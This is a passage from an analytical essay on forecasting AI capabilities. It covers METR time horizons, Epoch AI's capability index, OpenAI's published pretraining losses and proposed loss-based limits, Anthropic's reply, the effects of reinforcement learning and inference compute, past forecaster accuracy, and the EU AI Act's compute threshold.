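METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can score them. AI companies have begun to publish results from their own researchers' daily work, which is messier. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) groups the tasks that researchers gave to coding agents by how long each would take a person, and uses an AI classifier to judge the outcomes. Success rates generally rose from January to July. But over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one human intervention, whereas METR's agents work alone.

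OpenAI published a second instalment, *Research acceleration* (2026), on 18 November. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. Their success evidently depended a great deal on the kind of work, since they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models).

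Three days later, Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used OpenAI's report and Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon to argue that METR's chart and the forecasts built on it badly overstate what AI can do in practice. Naam compared 80% horizons. An estimate derived from the ECI put the best models on 1 September at 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal figures of about 12 and 9 minutes. Comparing each company's figure with the estimate for the same model gives ratios of 33 and 41.

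Estimates of this kind rest on a rule of thumb from the launch of Epoch AI's index, when five more points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's horizon. GPT-5 had 150 points and a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so a model with 174 points would be 4.8 doublings ahead, at about 64 hours. When Epoch AI noted the relation, nobody had observed it at horizons close to that long. Part of the gap that Naam found is therefore between OpenAI's data and an extrapolation, and neither is a METR measurement.

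METR had also warned that results would be worse on real work. Its contractors lack the background knowledge of a company's own staff, so they probably take longer, which inflates the time horizons. In METR's follow-up work, agents did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests scored it.

Naam answers three criticisms in an addendum: that the ECI may be the wrong measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies with data, and that some of the internal tasks may be impossible. The last could matter a lot, because an 80% horizon is very sensitive to tasks that fail regardless of length. If 15% of the tasks are impossible, an agent must succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, which makes its 80% horizon 3.7 times shorter under Ord's formula.

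The OpenAI figures may be an example of this. If an agent completes 46% of three-hour tasks, Ord's formula gives an 80% horizon of about 52 minutes, not 12. The 46% and the 12 minutes would both fit an agent with a half-life of 3.5 hours if 17% of tasks failed whatever their length, because they were impossible, badly specified or of a kind the agent couldn't do. This explanation has two adjustable constants, so two figures can't confirm it. But they suggest that the 80% comparison exaggerates the gap without accounting for all of it.

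Naam also found that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. If real work lagged METR's tasks by a fixed factor, forecasters could correct for it, but a growing lag makes the benchmark trend a poor guide to future performance on real work. Some of the slow growth may come from changes in the tasks, since researchers gave the agents longer and higher-level work as the agents improved, according to OpenAI's September report. It will be hard to tell how much until companies publish results on a fixed set of internal tasks.

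### Whether equal steps mean equal progress

Extrapolating an ability score assumes that equal gains in the score are equal improvements in ability. Gregory Lewis disputes this in his August 2026 essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. Ten degrees Celsius is the same amount of warming from any starting point, but nobody has shown that ten points on the ECI are always the same amount of improvement. The spacing between models' scores depends on the logistic curve used to fit the benchmark results. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, that curve counts a rise from 27% to 50% as one unit of ability and a rise from 50% to 88% as two. Other curves can fit the results just as well and would space the models differently.

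Lewis considers that problem fairly minor by itself, and thinks a larger one is that the index assumes a curve of the same shape for every benchmark. Without that assumption, the data determine only the order of the models. Benchmark designers also try to test whatever separates current models, so a change in the tests can look like a change in the pace of AI progress.

Time horizons have the same weakness, since the apparent size of a gain depends on the scale. If hours were the true unit of ability, the increase from about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 for Opus 4.6 would be larger than all earlier progress combined. On a logarithmic scale, it is one and a quarter doublings. Lewis argues that the ECI's steady line and the time horizon's steep curve show essentially the same progress on different vertical axes.

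This objection matters less when predicting how an existing model will do on a new test, which requires only a curve that fits models of similar ability. Relabelling the scale changes the curve and the scores together, so the prediction stays the same. But extending a straight line beyond the best existing model relies on the scale's spacing. The line has been straight on this scale for some time, which is a reason to use it but doesn't guarantee that it will stay straight.

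### Abilities that the tests leave out

A single index also hides differences between models. Epoch AI says a specialised model may have a low index despite being very capable in its field, and it publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. In one of its examples, a model with a general index of 155 does as well in mathematics as a typical model with 160. On a mathematics test with a difficulty of 160 and ARC-AGI's slope, the model's predicted score is 26% using the general index and 50% using the mathematics index.

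More scores help only with abilities that some test in the collection measures. Three scores captured 97% of the variation in Ruan and colleagues' data across eight benchmarks, but an ability that none of the eight required couldn't have contributed to that variation. HumanEval was the only programming test among them. Without it, the scores would have contained little direct information about programming, the ability that turned out to matter most for agents. To choose the right test, whoever assembles the collection needs to know at least one of the components that the target task requires.

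## What changes abilities besides training compute

Most of the forecasts so far hold a developer's methods fixed and vary only the size of the training run. But from one model to the next, developers also improve pretraining (the next-token training that determines the loss), change the training that follows it, and let the finished model do more computation on each question. Any of these can change which tasks a model solves, even if its training compute stays the same.

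Better pretraining methods, such as cleaner data or a more efficient network design, lower the loss for a given amount of compute. Researchers express the gain as a compute multiplier. In the Chinchilla example, the loss fell from 1.974 to 1.921 with ten times the compute. A new method that reached 1.921 with the original compute would have a multiplier of ten.

Outsiders can easily mistake such gains for the effect of larger training runs. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology article, reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said people tend to overestimate the compute used to train the company's models. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less.

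Post-training is the training that follows pretraining. Its most important part is now reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and training makes successful behaviour more likely. Inference compute is the computation a finished model does to answer, much of it used to write out intermediate reasoning. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) describes pretraining as giving a model knowledge and post-training as letting the model access it. The software that runs the model as an agent then lets it apply that knowledge.

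| What the developer changes | Pretraining compute | Loss after pretraining | Abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better pretraining methods | Same | Lower | Usually better |
| More or better post-training | Same | Same | Better on many tasks |
| More inference compute | Same | Same | Better on tasks that reward longer reasoning |

A forecast from compute misses all three changes. A forecast from loss includes only the first, because developers measure loss on the base model, the model that pretraining produces.

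### OpenAI's losses and the proposal for limits

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 base models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased internal model, all measured on the same fixed set of held-out code from its own codebase. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from a much simpler process, training a model to predict (or, equivalently, compress) a very large amount of data. If so, the loss measures progress on the most important part of AI development.

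The table gives some of the values, with the geometric mean of the probability that each model assigns to the correct next token. The values for GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese report on Anthropic's reply to OpenAI. The other values come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Mean probability of the correct token |
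|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Level at which Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Pachocki proposes that AI companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models reached a particular milestone. Publishing the losses shows competitors where OpenAI stands, but Pachocki thinks shared safety measures are urgent enough to justify doing so.

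A limit on loss has a clear advantage over a limit on compute because it also covers better pretraining methods, as a METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues. This matters because more efficient use of compute seems to be a large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

Setting the limits would require knowing which abilities appear at which loss. OpenAI published the loss of 0.76 after the model had produced major mathematical results, so the link between them doesn't show that anyone can predict abilities from loss. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky responded that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. People outside OpenAI could hardly have done so, since they had neither the test data nor the losses.

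Pachocki's forecast for losses from 0.68 to 0.70 was published in advance and gives a number, but it doesn't name a task. Almost any impressive new ability at that level could count as a success, and it's hard to say what would count as a failure. A much better test of whether loss predicts individual abilities would be to forecast that a model at 0.70 will solve a specific problem that a model at 0.74 won't.

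### The break in early 2026

Two days after OpenAI's post, METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which fitted two connected straight lines to the released models' losses in these data, leaving out the internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on how one fits the trend. Techkoll's Swedish article *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly four to ten times.

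The change in rate greatly affects any date attached to Pachocki's forecast. Going from 0.76 to 0.68–0.70 would take about five or six months at the new rate, but about three or four years at the old one. A forecaster extrapolating OpenAI's losses in January 2026, without knowing what its researchers were working on, would have had little reason to choose the faster rate.

The loss didn't fall steadily during the slow period either. At 0.022 a year, it would fall by 0.07 to 0.09 over the three or four years before the break, about as much as it fell in the single step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Mowshowitz points out that the losses of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little. "Seven times faster" is therefore relative to a period for most of which OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved.

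That makes a fairly ordinary explanation plausible. In *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that once it solved its problems, it could apply the research it had accumulated and use computing capacity it had been unable to exploit. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model known as Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By outside estimates, the largest training runs last three or four months, so the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra would have left time for another scale-up. gw doesn't claim to be certain that this is what happened, but considers it the default explanation and objects that METR left it out.

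On this account, the fast decline should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog. If AI systems are now doing enough of the research to speed up pretraining, the decline could continue or even accelerate. The two explanations fit the same 13 points but imply very different forecasts for 2027. Pachocki says another wave of fundamental pretraining advances could conceivably come as early as that year.

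The measurement may also explain some of the pattern. Mowshowitz suggests that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary usually splits the same text into fewer tokens, which raises the loss per token even if the model predicts the text equally well. For example, if a passage has 1,000 tokens and a mean loss of 0.91, its total loss is 910. If a new tokenizer splits the passage into 950 tokens and the total stays the same, the mean rises to 0.96. Without a correction, this increase could have hidden progress during the flat period.

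Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve may be an artefact. He objects that OpenAI measured the loss on code, which recent models see more of in training. OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out set is small. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape is an artefact but doesn't rule it out.

Anthropic's own loss curve, published on 4 December and going back to the first Claude model of 2023, provides a partial check. Techkoll reports that METR sees a faster decline in 2026 there too, though a less distinct one, perhaps partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was flat. Each company measures loss with its own code, so only the slopes are comparable, not the levels.

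Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute instead of dates. If the points after the break lay on the same curve as the earlier ones, OpenAI would only have started training larger models, and a scaling law could have predicted their losses. If the later points lay below the curve, better methods would account for the difference, and a forecaster would also have needed to predict those methods.

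### Methods that work only at scale

Better methods are hard to forecast from small runs when their benefit depends on the size of the run. Researchers call these scale-dependent algorithms. Suppose that methods A and B have the following losses above the floor E, where x is training compute divided by 10²⁰ FLOP:

A: 0.5 · x^(−0.10)

B: 0.6 · x^(−0.14)

| Training compute (FLOP) | Excess loss with A | Excess loss with B | Compute A needs to match B |
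|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.16 times as much |
| 10²² | 0.315 | 0.315 | About the same |
| 10²⁴ | 0.199 | 0.165 | 6.4 times as much |
| 10²⁶ | 0.126 | 0.087 | 41 times as much |

A researcher who compared the methods at 10²⁰ FLOP would reject B, even though at 10²⁶ FLOP it helps as much as a 41-fold increase in compute. Researchers can just as easily make the opposite mistake and choose a method that helps small models but does nothing for large ones.

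In this example, a researcher could still get the right answer by training several small models with each method and comparing the slopes, but they would need to measure the exponents accurately enough to distinguish 0.10 from 0.14. This comparison wouldn't work for a method that helps only above some size, because the small models wouldn't show the benefit.

In asking whether AI could greatly accelerate AI research, Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers the possibility that much progress depends on methods that emerge only at new scales. If so, progress could slow considerably whenever developers can't keep increasing training compute. Davidson treats this as an open possibility, and counts METR's statement that it foresees no bottlenecks as evidence against it. If methods do depend on scale, forecasters can't treat training compute and better methods as separate contributions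 and add them together, because ten times the compute may give a developer access to a method that the smaller run couldn't have used.

### Equal loss and unequal ability

Anthropic's reply to OpenAI focuses on what loss leaves out. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning (RL), and Techkoll quotes Kaplan's conclusion that large-scale RL greatly improved abilities while hardly changing the loss.

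The table shows the examples that oaoage reports from Kaplan's article. The losses come from OpenAI's release. The scores come from AECI, a capability index on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130, as it does on Epoch AI's index.

| Model | Loss | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI trained its reasoning models o1 and o3 with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. From GPT-4o to o3, the loss fell by only 0.002, but the index rose by 22 points. If AECI's scale matches Epoch AI's, that rise corresponds to an increase in the expected score on ARC-AGI's visual puzzles from 2% to 68%. GPT-4.5, a larger model without this training, has a loss 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, but its index is only 10 points higher.

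Anthropic's models show a smaller effect of the same kind. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

The near-identical losses of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 suggest that they share a base model or have closely related ones. If so, comparing them is a good way to measure how much ability a developer can add after pretraining. It is a less direct test of whether base models trained separately to the same loss have the same abilities, which Liu and colleagues examined with their artificial text.

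Kaplan also objects that a company could change its measured loss by adjusting its training mixture or the format of the evaluation, without making the model weaker. And a limit on loss might push companies towards reinforcement learning, which could be the more dangerous way to gain ability. Anthropic would prefer to combine measures of overall ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. It intends to share data on these measures with OpenAI and others.

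Loss is still relevant. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic's chart includes three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model had a much lower loss and was also clearly more capable than Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. From GPT-4o to o3, by contrast, ability rose while loss hardly changed. A forecaster who uses loss alone therefore needs to know whether the next gains in ability will come with lower loss.

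### How fast ability rises at a fixed loss

The examples above are pairs of models that someone chose to make a point. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated the average effect from 19 open-weight reasoning models, which are models whose parameters anyone can download. They were released between January 2025 and July 2026 and have between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured the loss of each one's base model on text newer than any of the models' training data, corrected for differences between tokenizers, and fitted

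index = a + b · loss + c · release date

where the index is Epoch AI's and a, b and c are constants. The constant c is the yearly gain in the index between models with the same loss. It came to 6.9 points, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. Over the same period, the best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so ability at a fixed loss rose 52% as fast as the frontier. The 95% interval for that share runs from 35% to 75%. The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in the index.

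If this result carries over to the leading closed models, which Ivanov describes as far from given, a strict limit on loss under Pachocki's proposal would at most roughly halve the pace of progress. The models in the data come from a period when developers were free to lower the loss, and a limit would change what they work on. If they put all their effort into post-training and inference, ability at a fixed loss might rise faster than 6.9 points a year. It might also rise more slowly, if each new base model makes further post-training gains possible.

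The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3, which came out less than a year apart, is about three times what Ivanov's yearly figure would predict. A regression line fitted to models from 2025 and 2026, when reasoning models already existed, can't measure how much the first large-scale use of reinforcement learning added. It would be just as unreliable for predicting the effect of another new kind of training.

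The release date also reflects everything that changed over those 18 months, so we can't tell from Ivanov's result how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, longer reasoning or training data that happened to resemble the benchmarks. The sample has only 19 models, and the estimate shifted more when Ivanov restricted the data to a single developer, though the error bars of every variation included 52%. DeepSeek V4 Pro is missing because it didn't fit on the available machine.

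One of the checks bears on Ord's objection to measuring loss on code. Ivanov measured loss on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture. The three losses correlated strongly and the choice between them made little difference, so a greater emphasis on code seems not to have distorted the comparison between open-weight models. It is still unclear whether it distorted OpenAI's curve, because the test included none of OpenAI's 13 base models.

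### What reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning could raise a model's success rate by making existing abilities more reliable or by teaching new combinations of them. The difference matters for forecasting because repeated sampling from the base model might reveal existing abilities as rare successes, but even a very thorough test of that model could miss combinations that it learns only during reinforcement learning.

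Improving reliability alone can greatly increase the pass rate. In the earlier example of a task with 50 components, a success rate of 88% on each gave a pass rate of 0.17%. If reinforcement learning raises each component to 99%, the pass rate becomes 61%, even though the model has learned no new components or ways of combining them. Someone who tested the base model 100 times would probably have seen no successes and concluded that it lacked the ability.

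This training also favours what a model can already do, at least at first. If only a correct final answer earns a reward, the training has nothing to reinforce unless the model sometimes succeeds. With a pass rate of 0.17% on each of 10,000 problems, 64 attempts per problem would produce about 1,100 successes to learn from, but there would be none if the model lacked a necessary component altogether. However, a model can learn from easier problems first, and those might supply the missing component or teach it to combine two skills it had only used separately. After enough rounds of training, it may solve problems that the base model would not have solved in any practical number of attempts.

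The equal losses of GPT-4o and o3 are compatible with both accounts, because the published loss is for the model before reinforcement learning. Raschka describes post-training as giving access to existing knowledge, which favours the first account, but this is a summary of how these models work rather than a test. Snell and colleagues faced the same uncertainty about fine-tuning.

Epoch AI compared four measures of ability and found that progress on three of them sped up by a factor of two to three around the arrival of reasoning models. Progress on the fourth, based on a version of WeirdML, did not speed up. In that test, a model has only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. The speedup seems to reflect training on particular kinds of work more than a general rise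 in ability, though one exception among four measures is weak and indirect evidence.

In a recent comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning may have sped up progress first at OpenAI and later at Anthropic. OpenAI's scores on Epoch AI's index began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, with only one such change at each company. Many people instead attribute Anthropic's speedup to coding agents helping with AI research.

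If that is right, a forecaster could have learned something about Anthropic's acceleration from OpenAI's, but would still have needed to predict when Anthropic would adopt the method successfully. The comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning because, as Epoch AI notes, heavier reinforcement learning, written-out reasoning and more inference compute all arrived within the same few months.

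### More computation on each question

In OpenAI's data, the loss began to fall much faster in early 2026, but neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's shows a matching break. In a METR research note of 5 December, which Techkoll summarises, Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich suggest that differences in how well models use inference compute could explain this mismatch. They propose that a model's results depend both on its base model and on how effectively it turns additional output tokens into better answers. OpenAI's models have differed in the balance between these. Both indices let models use output tokens flexibly, so they reflect the combined effect of the two.

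Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, Epoch AI's index rose by about 360 points for each unit that the loss fell. At that rate, a loss falling by 0.156 a year would add 56 points a year, more than three times the recent pace of the index's best scores. That gap needs some explanation, though the figure of 56 may be far off because the conversion rate comes from only one pair of models. If the lower loss did help, gains from better use of tokens may have slowed at about the same time, leaving overall progress on its old trend. METR presents this idea only as a hypothesis, in a note that had less review than its reports.

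If the hypothesis is right, tests with a small token budget can be misleading. Suppose that model X solves 20% of a set of problems with 10,000 tokens per problem and gains 5 percentage points with every tenfold increase in tokens. Model Y solves 15% but gains 15 points each time. With 10 million tokens per problem, X solves 35% and Y solves 60%, so someone who compared them at 10,000 tokens would choose the worse model for the larger budget.

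Extending those lines is risky too. Developers limit how long a model may reason during reinforcement learning, so that training doesn't show what the model will do with a hundred times as many tokens. It might keep finding and correcting its mistakes, or it might repeat an unsuccessful approach until the tokens run out. A small model may not benefit from the extra tokens at all, in which case results from a series of small models would not indicate how much a large one would gain.

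On 6 October, OpenAI released hundreds of new results on open problems in mathematics, all from an internal model. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much compute as three hours of thinking in ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive chatbot subscription. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates this at 1 to 20 million tokens, or 100 to 1,000 dollars. A test that stopped the model after 100,000 tokens would have allowed it 0.5% to 10% of the tokens it needed on average.

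OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems and obtained results on 372, of which 63% are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases. That is a success rate of about 9%, compared with 45% in an earlier announcement. gw guesses that the model behind OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, was GPT-6.2 Astra or a relative with the same pretraining. OpenAI says the same internal model produced the October results. OpenAI could therefore know the model's loss, its training and roughly how much computation it used. These are the same for every problem on the list, so they can't explain why the model solved one problem and failed at another.

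## What a usable capability forecast must state

Nobody can yet predict with confidence which problems a new model will solve, so a useful forecast gives probabilities. It also specifies in advance everything else that could change the result. A forecast with the entries below can turn out to be wrong, which is hardly possible for Pachocki's forecast of "further transformative capabilities" at a certain loss.

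| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Task and scoring rule | Repair one named fault in a named program. An attempt passes if the program then passes 40 hidden tests. |
| Training recipe | The same data mixture, network design and post-training as the current model |
| Elicitation | A million tokens per attempt, a code editor, no internet access |
| Distance extrapolated | From the current training compute to ten times as much |
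| Decomposition, or its substitute | Four possible decompositions, with a weight for each |
| Probabilities | 35% that the model never passes, 40% that it passes at least once in ten attempts, and so on |
| When to score it | When the larger model finishes training |

Real forecasting questions often leave one of these unspecified. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, asked a panel of experts about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test whose problems change over time. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 soon scored 33% on one quarter's set. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the answer is now at least 33%, even if later models do worse on later sets.

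A survey about 2025 by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, but OpenAI dropped that category, so the question had no answer. The survey also covered RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine-learning problems. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* explains that the final score came from Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven, and that other models might have scored higher.

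### A forecast for a task at 0 in 1,000

In the earlier example, a model failed all 1,000 attempts at a task. The task may need 5, 50 or 500 components, or it may need a component that the model lacks. If ten times the compute divides each error by √10, as before, three times the compute divides it by √3.

A forecaster with no reason to prefer any explanation could start by giving each a weight of 25%. To account for the failures using Bayes' rule, the forecaster then multiplies each weight by the chance of 1,000 failures under that explanation and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

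| What the task needs | Starting weight | Chance of 0 in 1,000 | New weight | Pass rate at 3× compute | Pass rate at 10× compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 components | 25% | 73% | 25% | 4.5% | 23% |
| 50 components | 25% | 19% | 7% | 2.8% | 14% |
| 500 components | 25% | 96% | 33% | 0.3% | 4% |
| A missing component | 25% | 100% | 35% | 0% | 0% |

The average of the pass rates in the last column, using the new weights, is about 8% at ten times the compute. This average alone is misleading because no single explanation predicts 8%. If the pass rate were certain to be 8%, the chance of at least one pass in ten attempts would be 57%. Calculating that chance separately for each explanation and averaging the results with the same weights gives only 40%, because there is a 35% chance that the model can't do the task at all.

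Now suppose the developer first trains a model with three times the compute and gives it another 1,000 attempts. The forecast for ten times the compute then depends on how many pass:

| Passes in 1,000 at 3× compute | Forecast pass rate at 10× compute |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% |
| 3 | 4% |
| 30 | 16% |

The forecaster would expect three passes from the task with 500 components. Thirty passes would fit 50 components best, though 5 components would remain possible. Even one pass would rule out a missing component, so any success by the intermediate model is very informative.

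If the model never succeeds, the forecast depends mostly on the weight the forecaster initially gave to a missing component. The next table varies that weight and divides the rest equally among the other three explanations.

| Starting weight on a missing component | Forecast for 10× after 0 in 1,000 now | Forecast for 10× after another 0 in 1,000 at 3× |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13% | 4% |
| 5% | 12% | 1% |
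| 25% | 8% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 5% | 0.07% |

If two forecasters start at 0% and 50%, their forecasts initially differ by a factor of less than three. After the second round of failures, the forecasts differ by a factor of about 60, although both forecasters have seen the same evidence and made no arithmetic mistakes.

The forecasts in the right-hand column are also too confident, because they assume that a missing component stays missing. Suppose the model has a one-in-five chance of acquiring the component between three and ten times the compute, and then passes half of its attempts. With a starting weight of 25%, the forecast is 12% before the intermediate test and still 10% after it. Almost all of that 10% comes from the one-in-five chance, and the failures on the intermediate test provide no evidence about that chance. A forecaster could estimate it from how often earlier models gained abilities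 that their predecessors had shown no sign of, but this requires a record of past tests and a judgement about which cases are similar.

### How recent forecasts did

In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) joined a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that, on four AI questions, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had considered 2.3% likely and experts 8.6%.

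The forecasters expected green hydrogen to become cheaper than it did, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than a rule that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts did considerably better than individuals did, but it didn't clearly beat that rule either.

Later forecasts also tended to be too low. The table includes results from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* and Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd, who writes about AI timelines, scored forecasts by several groups, including his own, in October 2026.

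| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems (experts, late 2025) | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% just after the survey closed |
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 (experts, spring 2026) | 3.4 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May |
| FrontierMath (Todd, 2025) | 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
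| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |

Todd finds that only AI company leaders tended to be too optimistic, and only slightly. The comparison is informal and the forecasts cover different questions, but the misses were large enough that a stricter scoring rule would probably not reverse the conclusion.

The forecast errors came partly from uncertainty about which trend to extend. Todd writes that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. The fast trend continued. Misjudging the overall pace makes forecasts for different abilities wrong in the same direction.

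The AI Digest's survey, in which 421 people took part, shows a different kind of error. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the best scores at the end of 2025:

| Test | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (1 = human experts' baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
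| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |

On the four tests with percentage scores, the forecasts were 6.6 points too low on average. If the forecasters had known the average rate of progress and added 6.6 points to every forecast, their typical error would have fallen only from 10.1 points to 9.8. They were roughly right about the average pace, but cybersecurity scores rose more than they expected and software repair scores rose less. Four tests are too few to show that this pattern is usual. The forecasters were also unusual, because half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

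Forecasters made both kinds of error about mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would not solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, until about 2054. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous questions, each with a million-dollar prize. In the panel's *Wave 2* (2025), experts put the chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one of them at 10% by 2027 and 20% by 2030. According to Todd, AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven, in September 2026.

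Todd had given this a 7% chance by December 2027, partly because Todd expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making original discoveries. Todd was wrong about the order in which abilities would arrive. But Todd's forecast of a six-hour time horizon by the end of 2026 seemed on track in October, so expecting faster overall progress would not have been enough to correct the mathematics forecast.

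Few of these questions concern a particular problem. According to a reader's comment on the LiveCodeBench Pro result, the best four models before GPT-5.2 had each solved one of the 15 hard problems, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five, including two that none of the four had solved. The best score rose from 7% to 33%, while the number of problems solved by at least one model rose from three to five. A correct forecast of 33% would not have identified the two new problems.

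Testing whether task-level forecasts work requires making many of them and scoring the results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on questions that resolve within six to 24 months, with more weight given to forecasters who have done well. A tenfold increase in compute takes about 17 months, which is within that range. The review also describes a contest from 2021 to 2023 in which machine-learning researchers improved by the second year, while superforecasters kept underestimating progress. How much a forecaster's track record should count may therefore depend on whether it comes from similar questions.

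### Rules that do without task forecasts

Regulators and developers can't wait for such records, so they use simpler signals to decide which models need close testing. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models with high-impact capabilities. The European Commission's *Article 51*, in the text in force since 27 July 2026, presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. A model with 100 billion parameters exceeds this threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

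This is only a presumption. The Commission can also classify a model on other evidence, including benchmarks, whatever its training compute. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, a provider whose model is above the threshold must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks, but can argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk.

Compute has several advantages as a trigger for testing. Developers have to reserve it before training starts, so they know in advance whether a run will cross a testing threshold. It is a single number that doesn't depend on the choice of benchmark. Lawmakers can also set a threshold without listing the abilities that worry them, which helps when nobody can name the components of those abilities.

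A fixed training-compute threshold, such as 10²⁵ FLOP, is a poor measure of ability because better methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute. If methods become three times as efficient every year, a model that once needed 10²⁵ FLOP will need only 3.7 × 10²³ after three years, well below the threshold. Meanwhile, hardware improves and more companies can afford 10²⁵ FLOP, so the threshold covers many models far from the frontier.

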